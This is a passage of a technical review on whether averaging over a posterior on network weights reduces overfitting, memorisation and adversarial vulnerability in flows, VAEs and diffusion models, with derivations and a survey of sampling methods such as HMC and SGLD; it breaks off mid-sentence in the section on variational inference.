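# Bayesian averaging over network weights as a remedy for adversarial vulnerability and overfitting in deep generative models

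## Generative models, their two weaknesses, and Bayesian weights

A generative model learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as images, text or the positions of atoms in a molecule. Deep generative models do this with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training normally produces one setting of the weights. A Bayesian approach instead uses a probability distribution over many settings, samples several networks from it and averages their outputs. Researchers have proposed this averaging as a remedy for overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely to describe new ones, and for adversarial vulnerability, where a small deliberate change to an input makes the model fail.

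Both weaknesses may come from relying on a single setting of the weights, which is why one remedy might treat both. Many settings fit a finite training set about equally well but disagree about inputs unlike the training data, so a model that uses only one setting inherits its arbitrary behavior on those inputs. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, made a similar argument about overfitting and overconfidence. When they rotated a handwritten 3 by 90 degrees, a conventionally trained classifier gave high probability to a wrong digit, while the confidence of a Bayesian version dropped sharply. The argument extends to attacks because an input tuned to exploit one network's arbitrary behavior may not fool networks that behave differently. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that averaging reduces overfitting, that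 it withstands attacks, and that disagreement among the networks signals when to distrust the model.

### Three families of model and their densities

A normalizing flow turns simple noise into data by a chain of invertible steps. Write $u$ for a vector of noise, usually Gaussian, and $x = T(u)$ for the data point that the network makes from it. Because $T$ has an inverse, each $x$ comes from exactly one $u$, and the change-of-variables formula gives the probability density of $x$:

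$$p(x) = p_u\big(T^{-1}(x)\big)\,\big|\det J_{T^{-1}}(x)\big|$$

Here $J_{T^{-1}}$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the inverse map, and its determinant measures how much the inverse map stretches or shrinks volume near $x$. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains the factor by conservation of probability. A small region and its image must hold the same mass, so density falls wherever $T$ expands space. If $T$ doubles a standard Gaussian variable, the density at zero drops from about 0.40 to 0.20. When a flow chains several steps, their determinants multiply. Designers often choose steps whose matrix is triangular, since its determinant is then just the product of the diagonal entries. Training is by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the weights to raise the sum of $\log p(x)$ over the training examples.

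State-of-the-art flows give exact densities for noisy images rather than clean ones. Diffusion and autoregressive models largely overtook flows in image synthesis before transformer-based designs revived them, according to *SRC-Flow* (2026). In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) report competitive results on ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 256 pixels. But Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flow Maps* that state-of-the-art flows depend on adding Gaussian noise to the training images to keep training stable. A separate denoising step then produces the clean image, and the density formula does not cover that step. Ruscio and colleagues designed their own family of flows partly to recover exact densities for clean images.

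A variational autoencoder (VAE) starts from a short hidden vector $z$, its latent variable, and a decoder network turns $z$ into a distribution over data. The density of a data point is an integral over every $z$ that could have produced it, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$, which has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. So a second network, the encoder, supplies an approximation $q(z \mid x)$ to the distribution of latent vectors behind a given $x$, and training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

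$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z \mid x)\big] \le \log p(x)$$

Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, show that the gap between the log-density and a VAE's lower bound on it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch, from the encoder's approximation to the true distribution of $z$ given $x$. A VAE can therefore bound the log-density from below or estimate it by sampling, but cannot compute it exactly.

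Diffusion models are trained on data to which Gaussian noise is gradually added until only noise remains. The network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noised data, at each noise level. Generation starts from pure noise and reverses the process. The reverse process was originally random, but *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) showed that it has a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow ODE (an ordinary differential equation), which matches the random process's distribution at each noise level. A continuous version of the change-of-variables formula then gives a density. For one diffusion model on the small CIFAR-10 images, the paper reports a negative log-likelihood of 3.28 bits per dimension (lower is better). Earlier work could report only upper bounds of 3.70 and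 3.75 for its two training losses. The two sets of calculations treat pixel values slightly differently, so the looseness of the bounds doesn't account for all of the difference.

Flow matching learns such a differential equation directly. Training draws a noise vector $x_0$ and a data point $x_1$, takes a point on the straight line between them, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and fits the network to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$. To generate a sample, one starts from a new noise vector and follows the predicted directions from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

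In principle, the deterministic forms of diffusion and flow matching give an exact density. In practice, Ruscio and colleagues note, computing it requires integrating along the whole path and estimating the trace of a very large matrix by random sampling. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022), the usual training loss also doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the deterministic model's density differs from that of the data when the learned score is imperfect. Language models that predict one token at a time avoid these problems, because multiplying the successive predicted probabilities gives the probability of a text.

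### Overfitting and copying

Overfitting in a model with a density usually appears as a gap between training and test likelihood. A sufficiently flexible flow can concentrate density in narrow spikes around the training points. The training likelihood then keeps rising while the likelihood of held-out examples, which lie between the spikes, keeps falling.

Copying of individual training examples is a different matter. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, describe overfitting as a global property of a model and memorisation as a local one, which can occur in some regions of the data while the model generalises well in others. Their score for a training example $x_i$ compares its log-probability with and without that example in the training set $\mathcal{D}$:

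$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D} \setminus \{x_i\})$$

A score of 10 means that including the example in training made it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more probable. Retraining once per example would take far too much computation, so they left out blocks of data at a time, as in cross-validation. For a VAE on CIFAR-10, the scores ran from about −180 to about 900, with a median of 97. Highly memorised images were not necessarily outliers, and memorisation could begin early in training, so early stopping does not reliably prevent it. A Bayesian method might close the gap between training and test likelihood and still reproduce particular images, so memorisation needs to be measured separately from that gap.

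Where densities are awkward to compute, researchers look at the generated samples. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, count a sample $\hat{x}$ as memorised if

$$\|\hat{x} - x^{(1)}\|^2 \le c\,\|\hat{x} - x^{(2)}\|^2$$

where $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ are the closest and second-closest training examples and $c$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The memorisation ratio is the share of samples that meet this condition. The measure is cheap and has blind spots. If the training set holds two near-identical copies of an image, an imperfect replica lies about equally far from both and escapes the count. Plain pixel distance is also easy to fool, as van den Burg and Williams warn, because shifting an image by a few pixels moves it a long way from the original. Common scores of sample quality are no help at all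 here: a model that had stored its entire training set would do almost perfectly on them.

### Adversarial perturbations

Most work on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers. A classifier with weights $\theta$ has loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ on an input $x$ with correct label $y$. An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$, no larger than a stated limit $\epsilon$, that makes the classifier mislabel $x + \delta$. The limit often applies to the largest change in any single pixel, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, and is small enough that a person would hardly notice the change.

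Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, downhill. The standard attacks hold the weights fixed and follow the gradient with respect to the input, uphill. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{adv} = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times and, whenever the result leaves the permitted neighbourhood of $x$, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. PGD is usually the stronger attack because it can follow a curved loss surface. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still labels correctly, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the limit $\epsilon$.

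A density model doesn't predict labels, so an attacker targets its likelihoods instead. The attacker can lower the likelihood of a normal input until it appears foreign, or raise the likelihood of a foreign input until it passes as normal. Either attack would defeat a system that uses a flow to flag anomalies in medical scans, an application that Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) have in mind in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*. They attacked Glow, a flow model, after training it on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation limit of 8 on a pixel scale that runs to 255, they raised the negative log-likelihood of a frog picture from 1.6 to 150. They also lowered that of a random noise image to 4.2, not far from the original frog's score.

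The effect of such a small change is easier to understand in the simplest flow, a linear one that fits a Gaussian to the data. Pope and colleagues show that, for a point at the mean, the most damaging direction is the one in which the data vary least. A step of length $\epsilon$ in that direction lowers the log-density by $\epsilon^2 / 2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance along it. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the log-density falls by 50, so the density shrinks by a factor of $e^{50}$. Photographs have many low-variance directions because neighbouring pixels nearly always have similar values. Any model that has learned the data well will therefore have some of this sensitivity, and it is an open question how much of it could be removed by treating the weights differently.

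### From one weight setting to a distribution

The Bayesian treatment begins with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution that expresses which weight settings are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood of the training data to give the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The denominator is an integral over every possible weight setting. As Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, explain, it is intractable for large networks, so every practical method approximates the posterior in some way. To use the posterior, one averages over it. For a generative model the result is the posterior predictive density:

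$$p(x \mid \mathcal{D}) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(x \mid \theta_s)$$

The sum on the right runs over $S$ networks, called members, with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ drawn from the posterior. The average is over densities, not log-densities. Generating a sample from the averaged model only requires picking a member at random and sampling from it. For a classifier, the same formulas hold with $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ in place of $p(x \mid \theta)$.

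Diffusion and flow-matching models fit this scheme less neatly because their training losses are not necessarily likelihoods. Gegenfurtner and colleagues replace the negative log-likelihood with the training loss, which gives what statisticians call a Gibbs or generalised posterior. This substitute is workable, but multiplying the loss by a constant changes the width of the posterior even though it leaves the best weights unchanged.

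The usual alternative to averaging is a point estimate, which uses a single setting of the weights. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the training data most probable. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate picks the peak of the posterior, which also depends on the prior. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the logarithm of the prior is a constant minus a multiple of the squared size of the weights, so MAP training is maximum likelihood training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate is the same as the maximum likelihood estimate.

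A method is Bayesian in the sense used here only if it averages over the posterior, and having a prior is not enough. Suppose a coin lands heads in all three of three tosses, and the prior on its bias is uniform. The MAP estimate is a coin that always lands heads, which gives tails a probability of zero. Averaging over the posterior gives tails a probability of one in five. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) draws the same contrast between optimisation and sampling. If a distribution has two equal peaks, an optimiser may correctly return one of them, but a sampler must visit both equally often.

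Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from not knowing the right weights. It differs from noise in the data, which would remain even if the weights were known perfectly. Suppose two classifiers both give a picture a 50% chance of showing a cat. They agree that the picture is ambiguous. Now suppose one is certain of a cat and the other is certain of a dog. The average is again 50%, but the doubt is about the weights, and more training data could settle it. The averaged prediction cannot tell these cases apart, so one has to look at the spread among members. For numerical predictions the split is exact:

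$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)$$

The first term is noise and the second is epistemic uncertainty. When members assign densities to inputs, the corresponding measure of epistemic uncertainty is how much those densities differ for the same input.

### Similar names for different things

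A Bayesian normalizing flow models the data with a flow and puts a probability distribution over the flow's weights. Trippe and Turner (2018) built an early one in *Conditional Density Estimation with Bayesian Normalising Flows*, with a posterior over the weights of the network that sets the flow's shape. They used it, among other applications, to model where people take taxis in New York. The flow describes the spread of locations, which would remain even with unlimited data, and the posterior describes how well the data determine that spread.

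A flow can also describe the uncertainty of another network. *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows* (2015) proposed flows as flexible approximations to distributions over latent variables, and Louizos and Welling applied the idea to weights. Transforming whole weight matrices would have taken too much computation, so their flow acts on a much shorter vector of random multipliers that scale the average weights. The network with the uncertain weights is an ordinary classifier. Overfitting is also less of a concern in this role because, as Trippe and Turner observe, the variational objective guards against it, whereas maximum likelihood training of a flexible flow on data does not.

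"Bayesian Flow Networks" describes a different kind of model, closer to diffusion models. The model uses Bayes' rule to update the parameters of a simple distribution over the data as a series of noisy observations comes in, and a neural network refines that distribution at each step. The network itself ordinarily has a single trained weight setting.

VAE terminology causes the most confusion because it already includes "posterior" and "variational inference". Kingma and Welling distinguish $p(z \mid x)$, the distribution of latent vectors behind a single input, which the encoder approximates for each $x$, from $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, the distribution of weights given the whole training set. A standard VAE approximates only the former and learns a single setting of its decoder weights, so it can overfit like any other network. Making it Bayesian in its weights requires adding a posterior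 over $\theta$, an extension Kingma and Welling sketched in an appendix to their original VAE paper.

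## What averaging over weights does to a density and to an attack

Much of what averaging can and cannot do follows algebraically from the posterior predictive formula, without experiments. The Gaussian calculations assume that the average is taken over the exact posterior. The inequalities that compare an average with the individual networks in it hold for any set of networks, even one that approximates the posterior poorly.

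### Overfitting in a Gaussian example

Take $n$ observations from a Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$ and unknown mean $\mu$, and write $\bar{x}$ for their average. Maximum likelihood gives the fitted density $N(\bar{x}, \sigma^2)$. Under a flat prior the posterior for the mean is $N(\bar{x}, \sigma^2/n)$, and averaging over it gives

$$p(x \mid \mathcal{D}) = N\big(\bar{x},\ \sigma^2(1 + 1/n)\big)$$

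The centre stays where it was, and the variance grows by exactly the remaining uncertainty about the mean.

The expected excess log loss is how much lower an estimate's average log-density on new data is than the true density's. For the fitted density, the excess loss is $(\bar{x}-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. Since $\bar{x}$ varies around $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$, the expected loss is $1/(2n)$ per dimension. For the averaged density, the mean squared distance of new observations from $\bar{x}$ is $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, which equals the density's variance. Its expected loss is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+1/n)$ per dimension, which comes entirely from its extra width.

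| Observations | Fitted density, excess loss (nats) | Averaged density, excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0477 |
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00498 |

A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Averaging removes about 19% of the excess loss with two observations and half a percent with 100. The rest remains because $\bar{x}$ still differs from the true mean.

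Averaging over weights reduces the gap between training and test loss by more than it reduces the test loss. In this example the expected gap is $1/n$ for the fitted density and $1/(n+1)$ for the averaged one, so at $n=2$ it falls from 0.5 to 0.33 nats. About 70% of that drop comes from a worse fit to the training points, and the rest comes from better prediction. A smaller gap in an experiment is therefore weak evidence of better generalisation unless the test loss also falls.

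In the Gaussian case, the averaged density beats the fitted one whatever the true mean is. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) credits Aitchison with showing this in 1975. *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* (2006), by the same three authors, proves that no other method has a smaller worst-case loss. In three or more dimensions, however, a prior that favours means near some chosen point does better than the flat prior for every true mean. The prior therefore matters even in the Gaussian case, and a prior over millions of network weights is much harder to choose well.

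Some of the benefit doesn't require a posterior. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) improves on fitted Gaussians by inflating their variance. In the example above, $1+1/n$ is the best inflation factor on average, so a single Gaussian with a well-tuned width would match the Bayesian answer. Averaging can add more when the members' densities differ in shape, because adjusting one width cannot reproduce the effect of combining them.

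*Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (Aslan, 2006) shows that for well-behaved models with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, the leading term of the excess loss is $p/(2n)$ for both fitted and averaged densities. Their losses differ only at order $1/n^2$. This expansion needs plenty of data per parameter. Deep networks often have more weights than training examples, and many weight settings fit equally well, so averaging could help them much more than the formula suggests.

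Maximum likelihood in a sufficiently flexible model has a worse problem than a misplaced mean. It puts all the probability on the training points themselves, as Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*. Suppose a model mixes one broad Gaussian with a narrow one that has centre $m$ and width $s$. If the narrow component sits on a training point $x_i$, the likelihood grows like $1/s$ without limit as $s$ shrinks, so maximum likelihood always favours a thinner spike. Averaging also accounts for how many settings produce the spike, and a thin spike covers $x_i$ only for a small range of centres. With a flat prior on the centre, the two effects cancel exactly because $\int N(x_i; m, s^2)\,dm = 1$ for every $s$, so thinner spikes gain no extra weight in the average. Whether the same holds for a neural network depends on how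 much prior probability falls on weight settings that produce spikes, which this formula does not determine.

### The average compared with its members

The averaged density does at least as well as the typical member on any data. The function $-\log$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives, for every input $x$,

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(-\log p_m(x)\big)$$

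The left side is the log loss of the averaged density, and the right side is the mean log loss of the $M$ members. Suppose two members give an observation densities of 0.8 and 0.2. Their losses are 0.22 and 1.61, with a mean of 0.92. The averaged density of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, which is lower than the mean but higher than the better member's loss. If the members swap densities on a second observation, each has a total loss of 1.83, while the averaged density has a total of 1.39. Averaging can therefore outperform the best member over a dataset, but only if different members are best on different inputs.

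Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that adding interchangeable members to an ensemble average never increases the expected loss if the loss is convex. Log loss for density models meets this condition.

The guarantee fails for classification error, which is not convex. Mattei and Garreau show that, for independent members and under further conditions, a growing ensemble eventually gets better on inputs where its limiting prediction is right and worse where that prediction is wrong. They saw this pattern in an experiment on skin-lesion images, where log loss fell steadily as members were added but overall accuracy showed no clear trend. Robust accuracy is also a count of right and wrong answers, so if an attack fools most networks in the posterior in the same way, adding members makes the wrong answer more likely.

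### Raising and lowering a likelihood

An average of $M$ densities is at most the largest of them and at least the largest divided by $M$. In logarithms,

$$\max_m \log p_m(x) - \ln M \;\le\; \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(x)\Big) \;\le\; \max_m \log p_m(x)$$

This range is tiny for images. With ten members, $\ln M$ is 2.3 nats, while the log-density of an image can be in the thousands. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, 2.3 nats is about 0.001 bits per dimension. The averaged density of an image is therefore in effect the highest density that any member assigns to it.

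Suppose a system accepts any input with a log-density above −3,500, and an attacker wants it to accept a foreign image. Nine of the ten members put the manipulated image at −5,000 nats and one puts it at −3,000. The averaged log-density is −3,002.3, so the image passes. The attacker needed to fool only one member, because the other nine lowered the result by only 2.3 nats. Against this kind of attack, averaging over $M$ members adds at most $\ln M$ nats of protection beyond that of the weakest member.

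The attacker doesn't even have to look for that member. The gradient of the averaged log-density is a weighted mean of the members' gradients:

$$\nabla_x \log \bar{p}(x) = \sum_{m} w_m \nabla_x \log p_m(x), \qquad w_m = \frac{p_m(x)}{\sum_{k} p_k(x)}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the averaged density. In the example, the member at −3,000 has almost all the weight, so an attack that follows this gradient mainly targets the member that is already closest to being fooled.

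Better inference would not remove the weakness. If a fraction $w$ of the exact posterior gives an input a log-density of at least $a$, the log of the averaged density is at least $a + \ln w$. An attack that reaches $a$ under only a millionth of the posterior therefore lowers this bound to no less than about 13.8 nats below $a$.

By contrast, an attacker who wants to make a normal image look foreign must lower its log-density under every member. If the attack lowers nine members' log-densities to −5,000 but leaves the tenth at −3,000, the averaged log-density is again −3,002.3 and the system still accepts the image. The protection this gives depends on whether a single perturbation can lower all ten at once.

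In the linear flow that Pope and colleagues analysed, it can. If the variance $\lambda$ along the attacked direction is known and the mean is not, averaging widens the density there by the factor $1+1/n$. The drop in log-density from a step of length $\epsilon$ then shrinks from $\epsilon^2/2\lambda$ to

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\lambda(1+1/n)}$$

With 100 training examples, averaging reduces the 50-nat drop in the earlier example to 49.5 nats. Uncertainty about the variance helps more because it gives the averaged density heavier tails. Under a standard uninformative prior, the drop is then about 35 nats with 100 examples, but almost 50 with 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Averaging leaves the sensitivity nearly intact because it comes from the data and all plausible weight settings share it. A deep flow may also have weaknesses that differ between plausible weight settings, and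 averaging could reduce those.

Classifiers fall between the two cases, since an averaged classifier works more like a vote. With two classes and ten members, an attacker has to fool six members if those six become fully confident in the wrong answer and the other four stay fully confident in the right one. If the fooled members are only 60% sure of the wrong answer and the rest are 99% sure of the right one, the attacker has to fool nine.

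### Scores that penalise disagreement

One response to the raising attack is to stop relying on the averaged density. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, score an input with the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which takes the mean log-density over members and subtracts its variance:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

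The experiments used five independently trained networks in place of true posterior samples. Even before the variance is subtracted, the mean of the logs is lower than the log of the mean. In the example with nine members at −5,000 and one at −3,000, it is −4,800 instead of −3,002.3. Subtracting the variance of 360,000 gives a WAIC of −364,800, so the system rejects the image by a very large margin. To get a foreign image accepted, an attacker must now raise the log-likelihood that all ten members assign to it and keep those values close together.

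Penalising disagreement between members also helps an attacker who wants a normal image rejected. Suppose all ten members give the image −3,000 nats and a perturbation lowers just one of them by 100. The log of the averaged density falls by only 0.1. The WAIC falls by 910, with 10 from the mean and 900 from the variance, and drops below the threshold of −3,500. The penalty thus reverses the asymmetry, making it hard to force the acceptance of a foreign input and easy to force the rejection of a normal one. Whether that is preferable depends on the use. In a medical scan, a false alarm leads to a second look, while a missed anomaly may do much more harm.

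The formula is also sensitive to units. For CIFAR-10, dividing each log-density by the number of dimensions divides the mean by 3,072 but the variance by 3,072 squared, so the penalty in the example shrinks from 75 times the size of the mean to about 2% of it. Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, write the WAIC with densities instead of log-densities. Taken literally, that version has almost no penalty when densities are around $e^{-3000}$, because their variance is around $e^{-6000}$.

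Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ignore the level of the densities and measure only how evenly the members share them:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}$$

The weights $w_m$ are the same as in the gradient formula. $D$ equals $M$ when all members give the input the same density and falls to 1 when a single member dominates. A low $D$ marks the input as foreign. If the input were added to the training data, the $w_m$ would be the members' new posterior probabilities, so a low $D$ means the input would change the posterior a great deal.

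At image scale, however, $D$ saturates quickly. If one member assigns an input −3,000 nats and the other nine assign −3,005, $D$ is already 1.12 out of a possible 10, and widening the gap to 2,000 nats only lowers it to 1. An input that every member rates equally improbable gets the full 10. The method relies on members disagreeing about foreign inputs, which the formula for $D$ does not guarantee.

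High density does not make an input typical, and no treatment of the weights changes that. Choi and colleagues give the example of a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, whose density is highest at the origin even though almost all samples lie about 28 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of roughly $e^{392}$. An attacker can therefore raise an input's likelihood by moving it towards a region that real data never occupy, and every member of the ensemble could correctly assign high density there. In a toy calculation with ten fitted Gaussians, Choi and colleagues found that the WAIC was also highest at the origin, although it worked better than they expected on real images.

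### What averaging does to copying

Each sample from the averaged model comes from a single randomly drawn member, and whether it counts as memorised depends only on the sample and the training set. The averaged model's expected memorisation ratio $R$ is therefore exactly the mean of its members' ratios:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \int R(\theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(\theta_s)$$

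Two members that copy 10% and 50% of the time make an averaged model that copies 30% of the time. The averaged model's rate is the mean of its members' rates, so averaging brings no gain like the one from Jensen's inequality. If each member copies different training images, averaging spreads the copying over more images without making it rarer. Averaging reduces copying only if the members, on average, copy less than the single trained network they replace. The same rule holds for any yes-or-no property of a single sample, including whether it is unrecognisable. If members copy less because they produce more noise, the averaged model also copies less and produces more noise.

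For diffusion models, there is reason to doubt that members will copy less. Baptista and colleagues show that the score function that exactly minimises the training loss on a finite dataset, unconstrained by a network's weights, leads the deterministic sampler back to the training examples. With a uniform prior and a sufficiently flexible network, this memorising solution is also the peak of the generalised posterior that Gegenfurtner and colleagues use. If the posterior is narrow, its members copy almost as much as the network at the peak. Members of a wider posterior lie further from the peak, but the width depends on the arbitrary scale of the loss, so the reduction in copying has to be measured in practice.

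The leave-one-out memorisation score of van den Burg and Williams behaves differently. Removing an independent example $x_i$ from the data divides the posterior by $p(x_i \mid \theta)$, up to a constant. Under exact averaging the score therefore becomes

$$M_i = \log \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p(x_i \mid \theta)\big] + \log \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[1/p(x_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

with both expectations over the full posterior. By Jensen's inequality it is never negative, and it is zero only if all weight settings in the posterior give $x_i$ the same density. An exact Bayesian model thus memorises precisely those training examples about which its members disagree. In the Gaussian example with two observations $2\sigma$ apart, the score of each is 1.5 for the fitted density and 0.81 for the averaged one. Averaging can therefore lower this score even where it does nothing for the share of copied samples.

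Diffusion models also allow a different kind of averaging, to which the identity for copied samples does not apply. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes picking one network before sampling, which samples from the average of the densities, from averaging the networks' scores at every denoising step. Averaged scores correspond loosely to a geometric mean of the densities, which is high only where all members are fairly high. The correspondence is loose because adding noise to a geometric mean gives a different result from taking the geometric mean of noised densities. For example, the ordinary average of two unit-variance Gaussians centred at −2 and +2 has a hump at each centre, while their normalised geometric mean is a single Gaussian centred at zero, where neither member puts much probability. Score averaging could in principle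 produce fewer copies than any of its members, or samples that none of them would be likely to make, but it does not sample from the posterior predictive.

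## Approximating the posterior over millions of weights

Bayesian averaging requires sampling weights from the posterior, and nobody can do this exactly for a deep network. Every practical method leaves out part of the posterior to save computation, so two networks that are both called Bayesian may average over very different sets of weights.

### Why the integral is intractable

For a network with two weights, a computer could find the denominator in Bayes' rule by adding up values on a grid. With ten grid values per weight, a network with $d$ weights needs $10^d$ evaluations, and even LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, has 61,706 weights. Sampling methods avoid computing the denominator because they only use the ratio of the posterior at two weight settings, and the denominator cancels in that ratio. They still have to find the tiny regions of weight space that hold most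 of the probability.

Those regions form many separate peaks, or modes, and some modes are copies of one another. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has $100!$, or about $10^{158}$, equivalent orderings. A sampler needs to explore only one of these copies, because they all give the same predictions. But other modes belong to networks that make different predictions, and missing those changes the average. The two kinds of mode are hard to tell apart because, with this symmetry, even distant weight settings may define the same function.

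The likelihood is a further obstacle because it multiplies the probabilities of all the training examples, so each exact evaluation needs a pass through the whole dataset. Ordinary training avoids this by using small random batches. *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks* (Millard, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on LeNet-5, using a method that moves a population of networks towards the posterior. A run took 10,659 seconds and reached 98.00% accuracy with the full dataset at every step, compared with 453 seconds and 97.55% with batches of 500 images. Using small batches for the first 90% of the run and the full dataset for the rest took 1,536 seconds and reached 97.84%.

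### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape. The height of the landscape is the negative log of the posterior, up to a constant, so probable weights lie in valleys. With a momentum vector $r$, the particle's total energy is

$$H(\theta, r) = -\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top r$$

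Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, set out the algorithm. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a new random momentum from a Gaussian.
2. Simulate the particle's motion in many small "leapfrog" steps. Each one adjusts the momentum by half a step using the gradient, moves the weights by a full step along the momentum, and adjusts the momentum by another half step.
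3. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$. Otherwise, keep the old weights and count them again.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, and every proposal would pass. Finite steps introduce errors, and a proposal that raises the energy by 1 passes 37% of the time. This acceptance test, the Metropolis–Hastings correction, makes the chain's long-run distribution exactly the posterior. The momentum carries the particle a long way between samples, so successive samples differ more than they would in a random walk.

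Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) would cover the entire posterior if it ran forever, but a finite run may miss whole regions. Every leapfrog step also needs a gradient over the full dataset.

### Sampling with small batches

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) turns ordinary training into a sampler by adding noise to each update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \tilde{U}(\theta_t) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\varepsilon_t$$

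Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\varepsilon_t$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\tilde{U}$ estimates the negative log posterior from a small batch, with the batch's log-likelihood scaled up to the size of the dataset. After an initial period, the weights at successive steps serve as samples. Langevin dynamics is equivalent to HMC with a single leapfrog step, so it explores more slowly. In Millard and colleagues' experiment, three leapfrog steps per iteration gave 97.55% accuracy, compared with 92.46% for Langevin moves with the same batches.

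SGLD omits the acceptance test, and it ignores the noise that comes from using a random batch. The effect is easy to calculate near a single Gaussian peak with curvature $h$, where the correct variance is $1/h$. If the batch gradient has noise variance $v$, the sampler settles at a variance of

$$\frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{1 + \eta v/2}{1 - \eta h/2}$$

With $\eta v = 1$ and a small $\eta h$, the variance of the samples is 50% too large. A smaller step size reduces the error but slows exploration. The error also varies between weights because $v$ does. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) derives a bias that such uneven noise causes in a related sampler and reduces it by rescaling the gradients. *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) instead estimates the batch noise, which is roughly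 Gaussian for large batches, so that the sampler can account for it.

### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One chooses a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$ and adjusts its parameters until $q$ is as close as possible to the posterior. In the mean-field version, every weight has its own Gaussian, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, independent of all the others. Training maximises

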